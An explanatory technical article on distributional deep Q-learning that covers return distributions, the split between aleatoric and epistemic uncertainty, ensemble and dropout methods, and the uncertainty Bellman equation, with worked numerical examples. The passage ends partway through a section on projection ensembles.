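# Uncertainty-aware deep Q-learning with return distributions: exploration, risk and the problem of using one estimate for both

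## Deep Q-learning, return distributions and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In Q-learning, a method from 1989, the agent keeps a number, the Q-value, for each action available in each situation. The Q-value estimates how much reward will follow on average. Deep Q-learning computes Q-values with a neural network. Since 2017, researchers have also built deep Q-learning agents whose networks predict the full range of rewards that may follow an action, with a probability for each, instead of only the average. Some of these agents also estimate how uncertain that prediction is.

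A choice between two levers shows why an agent might want to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. The agent has pulled the left lever 400 times, and the lever paid 10 points on half of the pulls and nothing on the other half, in no pattern. The agent has never pulled the right lever, but it knows that this lever always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0 or 10 points. The agent's forecast for the next pull is the same for either lever, a 50% chance of 10 points and a 50% chance of nothing.

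Yet the agent should treat the levers differently if it has 100 pulls left. Pulling the left lever every time gives 500 points on average. A first pull of the right lever gives as many points on average as a pull of the left, and it shows the agent what the right lever always gives. If that is 10 points, the agent stays with it and collects 1,000 in total. If it is 0, the agent goes back to the left lever and collects 495 on average from the remaining 99 pulls. The two cases average 747.5 points. One more pull of the left lever would teach the agent almost nothing. If a pull that gave 0 points also caused damage, say to a robot's arm, the left lever would keep causing it on half of all pulls, however much the agent had learned about the lever.

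### Returns, Q-values and the deep Q-network

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards (which may themselves be random) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return is

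Z(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its value. The return is random because chance can affect any step, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is its mean.

Q-learning rests on an identity due to Richard Bellman: under the best possible policy, the Q-value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. So after each step, having seen a reward r and a next state s′, the agent makes the correction

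Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the Bellman target. Suppose the current estimate is 4.5, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 5.5, and the estimate rises to 4.6. Most of that target is itself an estimate, which will matter further on.

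Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of Q-values with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network took the last four screen images of an Atari game as input and had one output per action. Training reduced the squared difference between the output and the Bellman target. With the same settings for every game, DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. A 2015 version played 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two techniques that this version used to stabilize training. Experience replay stores past transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, so that consecutive updates do not all come from the same stretch of play. The target network is a copy of the Q-network that is updated only at intervals. It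 computes the Bellman targets, which would otherwise shift at every training step.

DQN explores by the ε-greedy rule: with probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. The rule is crude because its random moves go both to actions the agent has never tried and to actions it has tried many times and found poor. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) point out in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* that an agent that tracks only the mean cannot distinguish the two.

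### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the return caused by chance, which more data does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent learns. Hoel and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, a work on automated driving. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) say that epistemic uncertainty guides exploration, while aleatoric uncertainty matters when the agent must account for risk. Other papers call aleatoric uncertainty "intrinsic" or "return" uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty "parametric" uncertainty.

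The left lever's uncertainty is almost all aleatoric. Its payoffs have a standard deviation of 5 points, but after 400 pulls the agent's estimate of the average payoff has a standard error of 5/√400, or 0.25. The right lever's uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and a single pull would remove it.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses epistemic uncertainty to choose actions. For each action, the agent draws an average payoff from its beliefs, and it takes the action with the highest draw. The draw for the left lever is close to 5, while the draw for the right lever is 0 or 10 with even odds, so the agent pulls the right lever about half the time until it has done so once. In general, the agent chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given its current beliefs. As those beliefs narrow, exploration fades without the schedule that ε needs.

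The other classical idea is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent adds to each action's estimated value an exploration bonus that grows with its uncertainty about that value, and picks the action with the highest total. In upper confidence bound methods, the bonus comes from a confidence interval around the estimated mean. If the bonus is c standard deviations of the agent's belief, the left lever scores 5 + 0.25c and the right one 5 + 5c, so the agent chooses the right lever for any positive c. The bonus must use the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the average payoff. The left lever's individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 5 points however many times the agent pulls it, so a bonus based on that would never shrink.

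### The distributional Bellman equation

An ordinary DQN has neither kind of spread to work with, because it outputs only means. Distributional reinforcement learning supplies the distribution of the return. It replaces Bellman's equation between averages with one between random quantities:

Z(s, a) ≟ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

The sign ≟ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The capital letters mark three possible sources of randomness: the reward R, the next state and action (S′, A′), and the return that follows from there. The right-hand side takes the return distribution of the next state and action, shrinks it towards zero by the factor γ, shifts it by the reward, and averages over the possible rewards and next states. If the next return is 0 or 10 with even odds, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, then the return is 1 or 10 with even odds. The Q-value is the mean of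 these two returns, 5.5, even though the return is never 5.5 itself.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) traces the idea behind the equation to work from 1973. Its own contribution was to build a deep Q-learning agent around the equation. A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so every such agent needs a finite way to describe one, and three designs for doing this have shaped the field.

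C51, the agent introduced by Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns in advance and learns their probabilities. It places 51 evenly spaced values, or atoms, between −10 and 10, at intervals of 0.4, and the network outputs a probability for each. Computing the target multiplies each atom by the discount factor γ and adds the reward, which usually moves the atom off the grid. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, the atom at 2.0 moves to 2.98, between the grid points 2.8 and 3.2. A projection step splits its probability between those neighbours in proportion to closeness, 55% to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which keeps the mean at 2.98. If an atom lands outside the range, its probability goes to the nearest end point. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between the projected target and the network's output, as in a classification task with 51 classes.

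QR-DQN, introduced by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), reverses this arrangement by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. For each action, the network outputs N numbers (200 in the Atari experiments), each with probability 1/N. The i-th number estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/2N, the value below which that fraction of returns falls. With N = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. These midpoints give the closest fit that N equally weighted values can achieve in Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between two distributions' quantiles across all levels. QR-DQN doesn't need a preset range of returns or projection onto a grid.

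*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) also stopped fixing the levels. Its agent, IQN, receives a level τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. During training, it draws new random levels for every update. To score an action, it draws a few levels and averages the outputs, so the Q-value is a sample mean. The network's size and the amount of training, rather than N, now limit how finely the agent can describe a distribution. If the agent draws levels only from the lowest tenth, the average estimates the mean return over the worst 10% of outcomes, a risk measure called CVaR.

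Across 57 Atari games, the median score, as a percentage of a human player's, was 79% for DQN, 178% for C51 and 211% for QR-DQN. IQN did better still and nearly matched Rainbow, an agent that combined C51 with several other improvements to DQN. DQN, C51 and QR-DQN all chose actions by the mean return alone and explored by the ε-greedy rule, so the gains came from learning the distribution, not from using it to choose actions. Bellemare and colleagues offered several explanations, including that a distribution gives the network a steadier training target and more things to predict, but they did not test these against one another.

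Later work has mostly refined the quantile approach. The basic loss allows a network to place its 40% quantile above its 50% quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists variants that enforce the right order, as well as a 2025 successor to IQN with a proof of convergence as the number of quantiles goes to infinity. QR-DQN is also still used as a base. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) added a running record of past rewards to the state and trained a QR-DQN-style agent that could aim for particular scores in Pong.

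### One quantile update in numbers

How does a network learn a quantile when it only ever sees single outcomes? It uses an asymmetric penalty. Let u be the observed target minus the current estimate of the quantile at level τ. The quantile regression loss is

τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0.

For τ = 0.875, an estimate that is too low by one point costs 0.875, and an estimate that is too high by one point costs 0.125. The estimate therefore settles high up, where only one target in eight exceeds it. (The 2017 paper's prose assigns the two weights the wrong way round; its formula has them as here.)

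An agent has four quantile estimates for some state, 0, 2, 6 and 10, at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Their mean is 4.5. The agent receives a reward of 1 and draws a return of 5 from its prediction for the next state. With γ = 0.9, the target is 5.5, as in the Q-learning example above. The losses are 0.125 × 5.5 = 0.6875 for the first estimate, 0.375 × 3.5 = 1.3125 for the second, 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875 for the third and 0.125 × 4.5 = 0.5625 for the fourth.

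The update follows the slope of the loss. An estimate below the target rises by ατ, and an estimate above it falls by α(1 − τ). With α = 0.1:

| Level τ | Old estimate | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | +0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.375 | 2 | +0.0375 | 2.0375 |
| 0.625 | 6 | −0.0375 | 5.9625 |
| 0.875 | 10 | −0.0125 | 9.9875 |

These steps depend on the target's direction but not its distance. The distribution becomes slightly narrower and its mean stays at 4.5, whereas Q-learning moved its estimate to 4.6 on the same evidence. An estimate stops drifting when its upward and downward steps balance, which happens when a fraction τ of the targets falls below it, as the definition of the τ-quantile requires.

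QR-DQN makes two changes to this scheme. It compares every estimate for the current state with every estimate for the next state, giving N × N pairs, instead of using a single draw. The version that scored better also uses a smoothed loss, which is quadratic for errors smaller than one point, because the slope of the plain loss stays constant as the error approaches zero. The target always uses the next action with the highest mean.

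The theory behind distributional learning uses Wasserstein distance, but an agent that tried to minimise that distance directly from sampled transitions would generally learn the wrong distribution. The quantile regression loss also solved this problem, because it gives unbiased gradients from samples and still finds the best fit in Wasserstein distance.

### What widens a learned distribution

In practice, the spread of a learned return distribution is affected by several things besides aleatoric uncertainty, although the spread was intended to measure only aleatoric uncertainty. Both 2017 papers state that the distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, as opposed to doubt about the estimate.

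The Atari emulator in C51's main experiments was deterministic, but the agent's predicted returns still spread over many values, often in roughly a bell curve. Bellemare and colleagues named three causes: state aliasing, the agent's changing policy and approximation errors. State aliasing occurs when screens that look the same hide different internal states. In Pong, the exact timing of a point depends on memory registers that the agent cannot see. Over five consecutive frames, the predicted distribution had two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. In a later lecture, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) gave a similar list: actuator noise, the dynamics of the environment, limited sensors, function approximation and a changing policy. Noise and dynamics are chance in the ordinary sense. Limited sensors are a borderline case, because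 more data from the same sensors will not help but a better camera might.

Some of the approximation error comes from the agent's design. When C51 splits an atom between two grid points, it preserves the mean but adds a little variance, 0.18 × 0.22 ≈ 0.04 in the example above. Dabney and colleagues noted in 2018 that C51 overestimates variance for this reason. These small amounts pass from state to state. With a spacing of 0.4 and γ = 0.99, they can build up over a long deterministic chain to a standard deviation of about 1.4, on a scale from −10 to 10. Bellemare and colleagues suspected that an effect like this caused the bell curves.

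Estimation error adds to the spread in another way. Suppose that every target in the quantile example were exactly 5.5, with no randomness. The lowest estimate would climb from 0 in steps of 0.0125 and need 440 updates to arrive. Until then, the learned distribution would show a range of outcomes for an action that has only one. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out that the width of the distribution before convergence is pure estimation error when the data contain no randomness, but a mixture that is hard to split when they do. Clements and colleagues likewise warn against reading the variance of the quantiles as aleatoric uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. This mixing of the two kinds of uncertainty in one learned estimate is called entanglement. The width due to estimation error is also a poor measure of what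 the agent does not know, because it depends on where the estimates started. Measuring that properly requires an addition such as an ensemble of networks whose predictions can differ.

The remaining source, and the hardest to classify, is the agent's own policy. Moerland and colleagues study deterministic environments and observe that the return distribution there comes entirely from variation in the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must make three correct moves in a row to earn 10 points, and slips on each with probability 0.05 because it is still exploring. Its return is 10 with probability 0.857 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 3.5 points, and all of it would vanish if the agent stopped exploring. Definitions differ on whether this variation is aleatoric. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count randomness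 in the policy as part of intrinsic uncertainty, while Clements and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty by the environment alone. More data does not remove the variation, which favours the first view, but the agent can remove it by behaving differently, whereas it cannot remove the randomness of a lever that gives random rewards.

In QR-DQN exploratory slips do not enter the target directly, because the target always assumes the best-looking next action. A changing policy still leaves its mark, as a derivation by Nikolov and colleagues makes clear. They write each Bellman target as the true optimal Q-value plus an error:

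error = (r − expected r) + γ · (current estimate for the next action − expected true value of the best next action)

In a deterministic environment the first bracket is zero. The second is zero only once the agent values the next state correctly, so its size depends on where the action leads. Suppose one action gives no reward and leads to a room worth 10 points, which the agent is still learning to cross. As the agent improves, its estimate for the room rises from 6 to 8 to 10, and with γ = 0.9 the successive targets are 5.4, 7.2 and 9. Another action ends the episode at once with a reward of 5, so its target is always 5. A network trained on both gets scattered targets for the first action and identical ones for the second, even though the environment is deterministic. Statisticians call this kind of noise heteroscedastic, meaning that its variance differs from one input to another. The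 scatter here is really drift, but a network fitting a distribution to those targets cannot distinguish it from noise.

### Stable means, unstable distributions

The changing policy also limits what anyone can prove, but convergence can be proved for a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues showed that applying the distributional Bellman equation once to all states and actions brings any two sets of return distributions closer together. The largest Wasserstein distance between them, across states and actions, shrinks to at most γ times its previous value. Such an operation is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point. Dabney and colleagues proved in 2017 that the operation is still a contraction when the agent keeps only N quantiles, provided that distance is measured by the largest gap between quantiles rather than the average gap.

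In control, where the agent improves its policy as it learns, the Q-values still converge at the usual rate, but the distributions need not. Bellemare and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. The first state always leads to the second, where the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of exactly 0 and a gamble with a reward of 1.01 or −0.99, each equally likely. The gamble is better on average by 0.01. Suppose the agent's estimates are perfect except that they put the gamble's reward at 0.99 or −1.01, so they are off by a distance of 0.02. The safe action then has the higher estimated mean, so the next update assigns the first state a return of exactly 0, when the true return is 1.01 or −0.99. The distance has grown from 0.02 to 1, although the mean for the first state is wrong by only 0.01.

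If the two actions tie exactly, some tie-breaking rules make the predicted distribution alternate forever between the gamble and the sure thing, while its mean stays the same. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether this happens in practice. It would hardly matter for an agent that acts on the mean, since it is indifferent between the two options. But an agent that subtracts a penalty for variable outcomes would calculate that penalty from a part of the estimate that is not guaranteed to converge.

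### Distributions over returns and distributions over values

The word "distribution" has two uses in this literature. A return distribution describes the returns the agent may receive when it acts. A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, can also have a distribution over the expected return, with each candidate Q-value weighted by how plausible it is given the data. For the left lever, the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, while the agent's belief about the average return is concentrated near 5. For the right lever, each hypothesis predicts a single certain payoff, and the agent is uncertain only about which hypothesis is true.

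Both 2017 papers use "value distribution" for the distribution of the return, but Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the belief about the expected return. They argue that an agent can judge where exploration will be useful only from this belief. Their agent learns a model of the environment and keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities. It draws each candidate value by picking a set of probabilities from that range, working out the return distribution they imply and taking the mean. Suppose an action earns 10 points with an unknown probability and otherwise none, and the agent's belief about that probability centres on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.4, the returns have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The belief about the expected return has a standard deviation of 1 point and narrows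 as the agent tries the action more.

Luis and colleagues also derived a Bellman equation for this second kind of distribution. It is harder to use because uncertainty about which state an action leads to is generally correlated with uncertainty about that state's value. To separate the two, the theory assumes, among other things, that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode, which is true of few real tasks. Their algorithm learns by quantile regression, as QR-DQN does, so both output a set of quantiles for each prediction. As data accumulate, their quantiles converge to a single number, while QR-DQN's stay spread out for as long as the environment is random.

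## How a network represents doubt about its own return distribution

A trained network has a single set of parameters, so it gives a single estimate of each action's return distribution. The 200 numbers that QR-DQN outputs for an action describe how the return may vary, but they don't show whether the agent has tried the action ten times or ten thousand. To represent doubt about those numbers, the agent needs several sets of parameters that all fit its data reasonably well. If their predictions for an action differ, the data are not enough to determine its return distribution.

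In Bayesian terms, each setting θ of the parameters is a hypothesis about the return distribution. Clements and colleagues work this out for a quantile network. Their prior, which holds before any data arrive, gives the parameters a normal distribution centred on 0. Each observed return z then makes θ more or less plausible, depending on how well the network's quantiles fit it. For the output y at level τ, the likelihood of z is proportional to

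exp(−ρ(z − y) / σ)

where ρ is the quantile regression loss at level τ and σ is a fixed length scale. Multiplying these terms over all returns and all outputs, and then by the prior, gives the posterior, which tells how plausible each θ is given the data. The θ with the highest likelihood is also the one with the lowest quantile regression loss. Ordinary QR-DQN training therefore looks for one good θ and ignores the alternatives.

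Each draw of θ from the posterior gives a complete set of quantiles, so the posterior is a distribution over return distributions. For the left lever, which the agent has pulled 400 times, nearly every draw puts half of the quantiles near 0 and half near 10. For the right lever, half of the draws put all the quantiles at 0, and the other half put them all at 10. When pooled across draws, the quantiles for the two levers look the same, but the variation is mostly within draws for the left lever and between draws for the right. A variance decomposition can measure these two kinds of variation separately.

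The width of the posterior depends partly on σ, a constant the designer chooses. The exponential formula above was chosen to match the loss and isn't meant to describe how returns are actually distributed. Halving σ squares each term, which has the same effect as counting every return twice, so it narrows the posterior without any new data.

No one can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Several methods instead produce a handful of networks and treat them as approximate samples from it. The methods differ mainly in what causes the networks' predictions to vary.

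### Dropout

Dropout uses a random mask to switch off some of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on particular units. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that if the network keeps using random masks when it makes predictions, its varying outputs approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. One trained network can then produce a prediction for each mask with little extra computation.

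The predictions disagree only because of the dropout masks, and the designer usually fixes the dropout rate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, with a fixed rate and a loss averaged over the data, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the spread of the predictions as wide as before.

A network with a single weight w shows why. It predicts the left lever's average payoff as w when its unit is on, which happens with probability 0.75, and as 0 when the unit is off. The squared error is smallest at w = 5. The prediction is then 5 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. As long as half of the pulls paid, this disagreement between predictions is the same after 400 pulls as after 4, even though the standard error of the average falls from 2.5 to 0.25.

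A later version of dropout tunes the dropout rate to the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that it does not guarantee how fast the spread will shrink.

### Bootstrapped ensembles

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data used, by drawing many new datasets from the original with replacement and repeating the analysis on each. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to Q-learning in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Their Atari agent has one shared convolutional network with ten output heads, each producing its own Q-values. A random mask decides which heads train on which data. At the start of every episode, the agent picks a head at random and uses its Q-values to choose actions until the episode ends, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

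In this design, the heads are meant to disagree because they train on different data and start from different random weights. On Atari, the agent performed about equally well whatever share of the data the heads had in common, so Osband and colleagues trained every head on all the data to save computation. The diversity then had to come from the starting weights and the heads' separate Bellman targets. Across 49 games, the agent reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, with similar peak scores. In a small regression test, the bootstrap also gave reasonable uncertainty estimates, while the researchers could get no useful ones from dropout.

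The heads can fail to disagree about states the agent has never visited when all the rewards in their training data are the same. If an agent has never received a reward, for example, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards. Every head learns to fit them and may well predict zero return for unvisited states too. More resampling cannot help, because it only draws on what the agent has already observed.

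### Random priors and anchors

As a remedy, Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018 giving each ensemble member a second network, called the prior function, whose random weights never change. A member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of its trainable network and its prior function, and training fits this sum to the data.

Suppose the prior functions of three members output 2, −1 and 4 for an action that always pays 5. The trainable networks learn to add 3, 6 and 1, so all three members predict 5. For an action the agent has never tried, training has not made the sums match, so the members' predictions usually differ, even if the agent has never seen a reward. How much they differ depends on the scale of the prior functions, which the designer has to choose, and a scale of zero reduces the method to a plain ensemble.

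For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure produces exact draws from the posterior if we add suitable noise to the data and a suitable penalty on the weights. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Osband and colleagues built grids of N rows in which only one sequence of N moves earns a positive reward, and each move towards it gives a small negative reward. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to learn such a task. In tests with 20 ensemble members and grids of up to 60 rows, only the ensemble with prior functions scaled well, and its learning time grew roughly as N³.

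In a second task, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, and every push of the cart reduced its reward. Only the ensemble with prior functions collected a positive reward. D4PG was among the agents that failed even though it learns return distributions, so learning one was not enough to produce exploration in this task.

Randomised MAP sampling puts the randomness into the weights instead. MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the single most plausible setting of the parameters. Training with a penalty on large weights finds this setting for a prior centred on zero. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, move the centre. For each ensemble member they draw a set of weights from the prior, the anchor, and train the member to minimise

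average squared error + (1/n) · Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − anchorᵢ)²

where n is the number of data points and λᵢ is the variance of the noise in the data divided by the prior variance of weight i. Since the penalty is divided by n, it loses influence as data accumulate. The members then draw together where the data constrain them, which dropout with a fixed rate does not achieve. Weights that the data do not constrain stay at their anchors.

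In between, the members agree too much. Pearce and colleagues show this for normal distributions, and the case of a single weight is easy to calculate. Let the prior variance be 1:

| Information in the data | True posterior variance | Variance across the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| As much as in the prior | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nine times as much as in the prior | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct the error, but the right width depends on how strongly the data constrain each weight, and that is impractical to know for most models. The error is fairly harmless for exploration, because the method is exact for anything the agent knows nothing about. But an agent that needed an accurate error bar on a partly learned value would get one that was too narrow.

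Clements and colleagues use this method to train the two networks from which their agent estimates its uncertainty. But evidence from deep Q-learning favours prior functions. Osband and colleagues tested a close relative of anchoring, which pulls each ensemble member's weights towards their random starting values. On the grid tasks, the agent did little or no better than one with a plain ensemble. They suspect that a penalty on a huge number of weights only loosely constrains the few outputs that matter.

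### Certain about an uncertain target

These methods come from problems in which the targets are observed data. In Q-learning, most of the target is itself an estimate, so the members of an ensemble can predict similar values even when the true value is unknown.

Suppose the action "walk" takes the agent to the right lever and gives no reward. The agent has walked there 400 times but has never pulled the lever, which gives a reward of either 0 or 10. With γ = 0.9, the true value of "walk" is therefore either 0 or 9. The agent estimates the lever's value at 5, so the Bellman target for "walk" is 4.5 every time. A network trained on 400 identical targets fits them almost perfectly, and so does every other member of an ensemble that shares the target.

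Moerland and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to a 1998 paper by Dearden, Friedman and Russell, *Bayesian Q-learning*. The agent in that paper held a belief about the mean and variance of the return for each action in each state, in a form that can be updated exactly. The exact update requires independent samples of the whole return, but after each step the agent has only the next reward and its own beliefs about what follows, so the update does not apply directly. Moerland and colleagues distinguish "local" uncertainty, which shrinks with every visit as in ordinary supervised learning, from "global" uncertainty, which also depends on what the agent knows about later states.

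Better inference at each state would not solve the problem. Osband and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a target Y that is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. If a network fits an independent normal variable X, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, by minimising the expected squared error, then

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − m)² + σ² + s²

The minimum is at μ = m and σ = 0, so the network's own uncertainty vanishes however uncertain the target is. Clements and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their agent. Both of its auxiliary networks train on the same QR-DQN targets, so their disagreement measures "one-step" epistemic uncertainty. This still directs the agent to actions it has rarely tried, but not to familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

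One solution is to give each ensemble member its own targets, as bootstrapped DQN does. If three heads estimate the right lever's value at 2, 5 and 8, their targets for "walk" are 1.8, 4.5 and 7.2, and the disagreement passes back to the earlier state. This requires keeping several value estimates separate throughout training. The alternative is to pass back an explicit measure of spread.

### The Double Uncertain Value Network

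Moerland and colleagues combined that approach with dropout in 2017. For each action, their network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian return distribution. Both numbers vary with the dropout mask, so the network represents a distribution over Gaussians. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a similar structure in some of its DQN variants, with a Gaussian to represent chance and sampled parameters to represent lack of knowledge.

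After a step with reward r, the agent samples a next action a′ from its policy and moves the two outputs towards these targets:

- for the mean, r + γ μ(s′, a′)
- for the standard deviation, γ σ(s′, a′)

The agent computes both targets with a new dropout mask, so doubt about the next state's Gaussian also affects the update. It chooses actions by two-stage Thompson sampling. It first draws one dropout mask, which fixes a μ and a σ for every action, then draws one return from each action's Gaussian and takes the action with the highest return.

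The rule for σ passes back the spread within each next distribution but ignores the gap between their means. If an action leads to a state where the agent chooses with even odds between an exit that always gives a return of 0 and another that always gives 10, both exits have a σ of 0. The rule therefore gives the earlier action a σ of 0, although its return varies. The environments in the paper are deterministic, so the rewards add no spread either, and σ can only converge to zero. Until then, it mostly reflects the network's initial weights. It therefore behaves more like a measure of learning progress than of the spread of the return, which may be part of the reason it helps with exploration. Moerland and colleagues also tried passing back random draws from the next distribution, which can capture the gap between means, and report comparable results.

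Their main test was a chain of states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step along the chain and the other ends the episode. Which action does which varies at random from state to state, and only the end of the chain gives a reward. In a chain of N states, an agent that acts at random fails 2^(N−1) − 1 times on average before it first reaches the end. That is 511 failed episodes for a chain of 10 states and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a chain of 100.

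Moerland and colleagues compared ε-greedy exploration, with ε fixed at 0.05, against Thompson sampling from dropout alone, the Gaussian alone, and both together. They ran each method five times. The ε-greedy agent never learned, even on the shortest chain. All three Thompson samplers learned, and the combination did best. They struggled at length 100 but sometimes found the reward, so the researchers suspected unstable training more than poor exploration. Five runs are too few to rank the three samplers with much confidence, but they all clearly outperformed ε-greedy.

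The ε-greedy agent did learn an easier version of the chain where the same action is always correct, because a network readily generalises "always go right" from a few states to all of them.

On standard control tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection, such as CartPole and LunarLander, the gap mostly disappeared. The Thompson samplers learned good policies on every task. The ε-greedy agent was somewhat unstable on a few but did reasonably well overall. Rewards come quickly in many such tasks, so an agent that first checks every option has less of an advantage.

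The method depends on the environment being deterministic. If all the variation in the return comes from the agent's own choices, a high draw is a result that the agent might learn to repeat. It can't learn to repeat a high return that came from chance. Suppose the agent's Gaussian for the left lever has the correct mean of 5 and standard deviation of 5, and another lever always pays 6. A draw for the left lever would exceed 6 about 42% of the time, and the agent would keep choosing the worse lever that often, however much it had learned. Moerland and colleagues say that in stochastic environments an agent should act on the return averaged over this noise.

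### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The remaining need is for a quantity that passes back lack of knowledge and leaves chance out. In the same year, O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, defined one for the variance of the agent's belief about a Q-value. With discounting, it reads

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² · E[u(s′, a′)]

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from limited data about the action's reward and the state it leads to. The expectation is over the next states and actions under the agent's policy. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

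The equation gives the right answer for the lever. A payoff of 0 or 10 with even odds has a variance of 25. After 400 walks, the local uncertainty of "walk" is close to zero, so u is 0.81 × 25, or 20.25. The standard deviation is therefore 4.5, the same as for a value that is 0 or 9 with even odds.

O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, u is never smaller than the true variance of the belief. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the agent never returns to a state within an episode. The theory of Luis and colleagues also makes the second assumption.

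The equation adds up variances, whereas many exploration bonuses use standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two actions. One leads to a single uncertain reward, and the other leads to a chain of H smaller rewards whose independent uncertainties add up to the same total variance. The equation correctly gives both actions the same uncertainty. Adding up standard deviations instead makes the second action look √H times as uncertain, or about three times for H = 10. The agent would then have to try it ten times as often before the two bonuses were equal. In a simulation where the chain was the worse option, an agent with such a bonus took much longer to find that out.

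For Atari games, the agent had to estimate ν without counting visits. It treated the last hidden layer of the Q-network as a list of features and used a formula from linear regression to calculate how well past data covered the current features. A second output of the network learned u from Bellman targets. The agent explored by drawing a value for each action from a Gaussian with mean Q and variance proportional to u.

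Replacing ε-greedy exploration with this method improved DQN on 51 of 57 games. The median score rose from 79% of a human player's to 95%, and to 126% in a version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. A DQN with a conventional exploration bonus reached 77%. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the 150-step version was scoring around 3,000 points by the end of a longer run. The proof does not cover these results, because Atari games contain loops, the policy keeps changing, and both ν and u are approximations. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) applied the approach to planning, again learning the total uncertainty from local uncertainties with Bellman-style targets.

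### Projection ensembles

The uncertainty Bellman equation concerns the mean return. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2024) looked for a counterpart for whole return distributions, and they found a new source of disagreement in how networks represent those distributions.

PE-DQN pairs a C51 network with a QR-DQN network. Both learn from the same target, an equal mixture of the two networks' predictions for the next state. Each network converts that target into its own format, a step called projection. With plenty of data, the two networks' predictions are nearly the same. C51 adjusts probabilities and QR-DQN adjusts values, so they generalise differently away from the data and their predictions diverge. PE-DQN measures this difference by Wasserstein distance.

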